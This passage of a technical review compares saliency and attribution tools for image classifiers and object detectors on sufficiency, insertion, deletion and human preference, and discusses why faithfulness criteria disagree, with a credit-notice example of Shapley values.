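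The results also show that the separate maps DExT makes for the class and the box aren't always the best available explanations of those parts of the detection. For EfficientDet-D0 with Guided Backpropagation, a map that merged the class and box explanations predicted changes in the class probability better than the class map did. With the SmoothGrad version of Guided Backpropagation, the class map did better.

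Padmanabhan and colleagues also asked 52 people to compare pairs of explanations of the same output without knowing which methods had made them. The researchers treated each comparison as a game and calculated Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. People preferred SmoothGrad with Guided Backpropagation for SSD and EfficientDet-D0, and SmoothGrad with Integrated Gradients for Faster R-CNN.

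The paper describes these preferences as consistent with the automatic metrics, and overall they are, since the two SmoothGrad methods also have the best combined totals in the table. But SSD is the only detector for which people preferred the method that scored best on the metrics. Each person compared seven pairs, for 364 comparisons in total. With three detectors and six possible pairs of methods, that is about 20 answers for each pair on each detector, too few to separate methods of similar quality.

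### Nine tools on image classifiers

Chockler and colleagues ran the broadest test of sufficient sets. They took maps from nine tools, including their own tool ReX, and applied the same greedy extraction to each. The models were the classifiers ResNet50, ViT and ConvNext. This is the average share of the image that each tool needed to recover the label on the VOC photographs:

| Tool | Access | ResNet50 | ViT | ConvNext |
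|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | Black-box | 0.043 | 0.221 | 0.036 |
| Grad-CAM | White-box | 0.083 | 0.715 | 0.056 |
| LIME | Black-box | 0.112 | 0.277 | 0.069 |
| RISE | Black-box | 0.127 | 0.405 | 0.076 |
| NoiseTunnel | Grey-box | 0.287 | 0.499 | 0.197 |
| GradientSHAP | Grey-box | 0.389 | 0.502 | 0.227 |
| LRP | White-box | 0.394 | not run | not run |
| Integrated Gradients | Grey-box | 0.490 | 0.565 | 0.415 |
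| KernelSHAP | Black-box | 0.774 | 0.669 | 0.574 |

NoiseTunnel, which adds noise to copies of the image before applying Integrated Gradients, made the sets smaller on all three models. LRP results are available only for ResNet50 because the version in the software library that Chockler and colleagues used would not run on the other two.

ReX, a black-box tool, needed the fewest pixels on all three models. KernelSHAP, also black-box, needed the most on ResNet50 and ConvNext. A black-box tool can therefore beat a white-box one, but the results don't show that black-box access is better in general.

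Grad-CAM was second on ResNet50 and ConvNext and last on ViT, where its sets were more than three times as large as ReX's. Grad-CAM normally uses the last convolutional layer, but the only convolutional layer in this ViT is at the start, where the model divides the image into patches. Grad-CAM might have produced a better map from a different layer, so the ViT result does not show how white-box tools perform on transformers in general.

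Even a reliable difference in size may have little practical value. On ImageNet with ConvNext, ReX's sets averaged 2.9% of the image and Grad-CAM's averaged 3.4%, a difference of about 250 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. If Chockler and colleagues are right that shrinking ReX's explanations further would not be useful, this difference hardly matters.

Including extraction, ReX took about 6 seconds per image and Grad-CAM about 4. For the maps alone, LIME took about 4 seconds, the gradient-based grey-box methods about 3 and RISE about 10. Chockler and colleagues conclude that there is little trade-off between quality and computing time. Their conclusion is reasonable when the goal is a sufficient set, because Grad-CAM loses most of its speed advantage during extraction. When only a heatmap is needed, Grad-CAM produces one almost immediately.

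Some results depend on the type of image as well as the model. LIME first divides an image into areas of similar colour and texture. Chockler and colleagues cite a study of brain scans in which it did worse because these areas had no medical meaning. ReX divides images randomly and didn't have this problem, though two of its developers worked on that study.

### How the metric decides the winner

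Chockler and colleagues also reported insertion, deletion and the share of each extracted set that lay inside a human-drawn outline of the object. The winner changed with the metric, the model and the dataset. ECSSD is a collection of complex photographs with the main object outlined:

| Model and dataset | Smallest set | Best insertion | Best deletion | Largest share inside object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
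| ResNet50, VOC | ReX, 0.043 | ReX, 1.222 | GradientSHAP, 0.065 | ReX, 0.643 |
| ResNet50, ECSSD | ReX, 0.042 | ReX, 1.218 | GradientSHAP, 0.098 | Grad-CAM, 0.665 |
| ViT, VOC | ReX, 0.221 | LIME, 0.719 | GradientSHAP, 0.055 | ReX, 0.550 |
| ConvNext, VOC | ReX, 0.036 | ReX, 0.876 | GradientSHAP, 0.100 | ReX, 0.630 |

GradientSHAP had the best deletion score in all four rows. On ResNet50 and VOC, however, its sufficient sets were nine times as large as ReX's, so a researcher who reported only deletion would have recommended a tool that does badly at finding small sufficient sets.

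ReX outperformed the other tools on insertion with ResNet50, but with ViT, LIME scored higher than ReX on both VOC and ImageNet. These results only partly support Chockler and colleagues' claim that ReX outperforms the other tools on insertion.

The result for ECSSD also depends on the measure used. With ResNet50, 66.5% of Grad-CAM's set lay inside the object, compared with 62.1% of ReX's, but Grad-CAM's sets were twice as large. They therefore included more background, roughly 2.8% of the image compared with 1.6% for ReX, estimated by multiplying the average set size by the average share outside the object. Chockler and colleagues prefer to measure the absolute amount of background, which favours small sets. The share inside the object is a better measure of how likely a highlighted pixel is to belong to the object.

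The ranking of explanation methods for detectors can also depend on which output is measured. In Gu and colleagues' results for COCO, D-RISE had a very slightly better deletion score than D-HSIC when they measured the class score (0.089 against 0.090), but a worse one, by a larger margin, when they measured IoU (0.364 against 0.330). Someone studying why the box moves could reasonably choose D-HSIC, even though D-RISE did better on deletion when the score combined the class and the box.

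### What carries over from classifiers to detectors?

The extraction procedure also works for detectors once the researcher decides what counts as the same detection, but the tools may rank differently. On ResNet50, Grad-CAM did much better than the methods that calculate gradients at individual pixels. Its insertion AUC on VOC was 1.05, compared with 0.59 for GradientSHAP and 0.49 for Integrated Gradients. On YOLOv3, Petsiuk and colleagues found that plain gradients beat Grad-CAM on every measure. The two comparisons used different pixel-level methods, so this is not a strict reversal. But Grad-CAM loses information about position, which is a good reason to expect the ranking to change on images with several similar objects.

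The set sizes don't apply to detectors either, because the object may fill only a small part of the image and the set may also have to preserve the bounding box. ReX's lead over Grad-CAM on classifiers is a reason to test a similar search on detectors, but it doesn't show how large the lead would be there.

### Why faithfulness criteria disagree

Shanklin and colleagues call two criteria "rank-non-equivalent" if, for some model and input, the two criteria rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. They prove that sufficiency, comprehensiveness and a third criterion, infidelity, are rank-non-equivalent.

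Infidelity treats the importance scores as a prediction of how much the model's score will change. If φ is the list of importance scores, x the input, s the model's score and I a change subtracted from the input, then:

infidelity = average over I of (φ · I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

Lower values are better. A value of 0 means that the explanation predicts every tested change exactly.

The proof uses an artificial model with four features. Its score is 20 when all four are present, and removing feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 by itself lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1. Infidelity tests these four removals. The other two criteria test the two features that each explanation ranks highest:

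| Importance scores | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation is best on one criterion. The first perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but its top two features alone give a score of only 1. Features 2 and 3 together give a score of 7, so the second explanation is best on sufficiency. Removing features 3 and 4 leaves a score of 1, so the third is best on comprehensiveness. The explanations disagree even though adding a feature never lowers the model's score.

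This example proves that the criteria can disagree, but not that they often do. Shanklin and colleagues ran no experiments on images or detectors. The ReX results are better evidence that such disagreement matters in practice, because the best tool on deletion was far from the best on insertion or set size, even when scores were averaged over a whole dataset.

To show where criteria differ, Shanklin and colleagues write them in one general form:

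faithfulness = A over ω drawn from ν of ℓ(ω; s)

The formula has three parts for the researcher to choose:

1. ν determines which altered inputs to compare with the original. For an insertion curve, these are images with only the top-ranked pixels visible.
2. ℓ determines what counts as a good response to each altered input. For insertion, this is a high score for the original class.
3. A determines how to combine the results, usually by averaging them.

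Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight existing criteria in this form and show that each still ranks explanations as it did before. For example, comprehensiveness and AOPC both use the drop in the model's score as ℓ. They differ in ν because comprehensiveness removes one chosen set, while AOPC removes sets of increasing size. ROAR doesn't fit the formula because it trains a new model.

Shanklin and colleagues then consider three possible reasons for the disagreement. Researchers might mean different things by "faithful", they might agree on the meaning but test different claims, or they might measure the same quantity with different errors. The paper argues mainly for the second. A heatmap that highlights a dog's head doesn't show whether the head is enough for the detection, whether the detection needs it, or how far the confidence would fall without it. Each criterion tests one of these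 claims, and an explanation can be right about one and wrong about another.

Shanklin and colleagues' argument is convincing for sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which measure different properties even when there is no measurement error. It is less complete for image masking. If two deletion tests disagree because one blacks out pixels and the other blurs them, the detector may be responding unpredictably to unfamiliar images, which is closer to measurement error. They leave open whether the choice of replacement value is part of the claim being tested or part of the measurement.

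Lenders in the United States who refuse someone credit must state the principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed finding these reasons by comparing the applicant with an approved reference applicant. The lender would use Shapley values to divide the difference in their scores among factors such as credit history, then report the factors with the largest shares.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the reference should be an applicant who was only just approved, because the notice is supposed to explain why the rejected applicant fell short. The Wells Fargo method allows this, but its published example uses a much stronger applicant. In image tests, the masking value similarly determines what the original pixels are compared with.

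Using Shapley values is harder to justify. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything without the other. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values divide the 4 points equally, 2 points each, so a notice with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either of the listed factors. If the record of credit use was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

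Shanklin and colleagues don't conclude that Shapley values are always wrong here. If either of two problems were enough on its own to add the 4 points, correcting only one would change nothing, so a method based on single corrections would give neither any importance. They recommend that evaluators publish the choices behind their criterion and a justification based on the explanation's form, its purpose and the rules that apply to it.

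For detectors, researchers also have to choose the score s, which the formula doesn't specify. It could be the class score, the IoU or their product, and the D-HSIC results show that this choice can change which tool performs best. An engineer investigating why a detector draws a box too wide could reasonably use a deletion test that measures IoU, because the aim is to find which pixels the box's position depends on.
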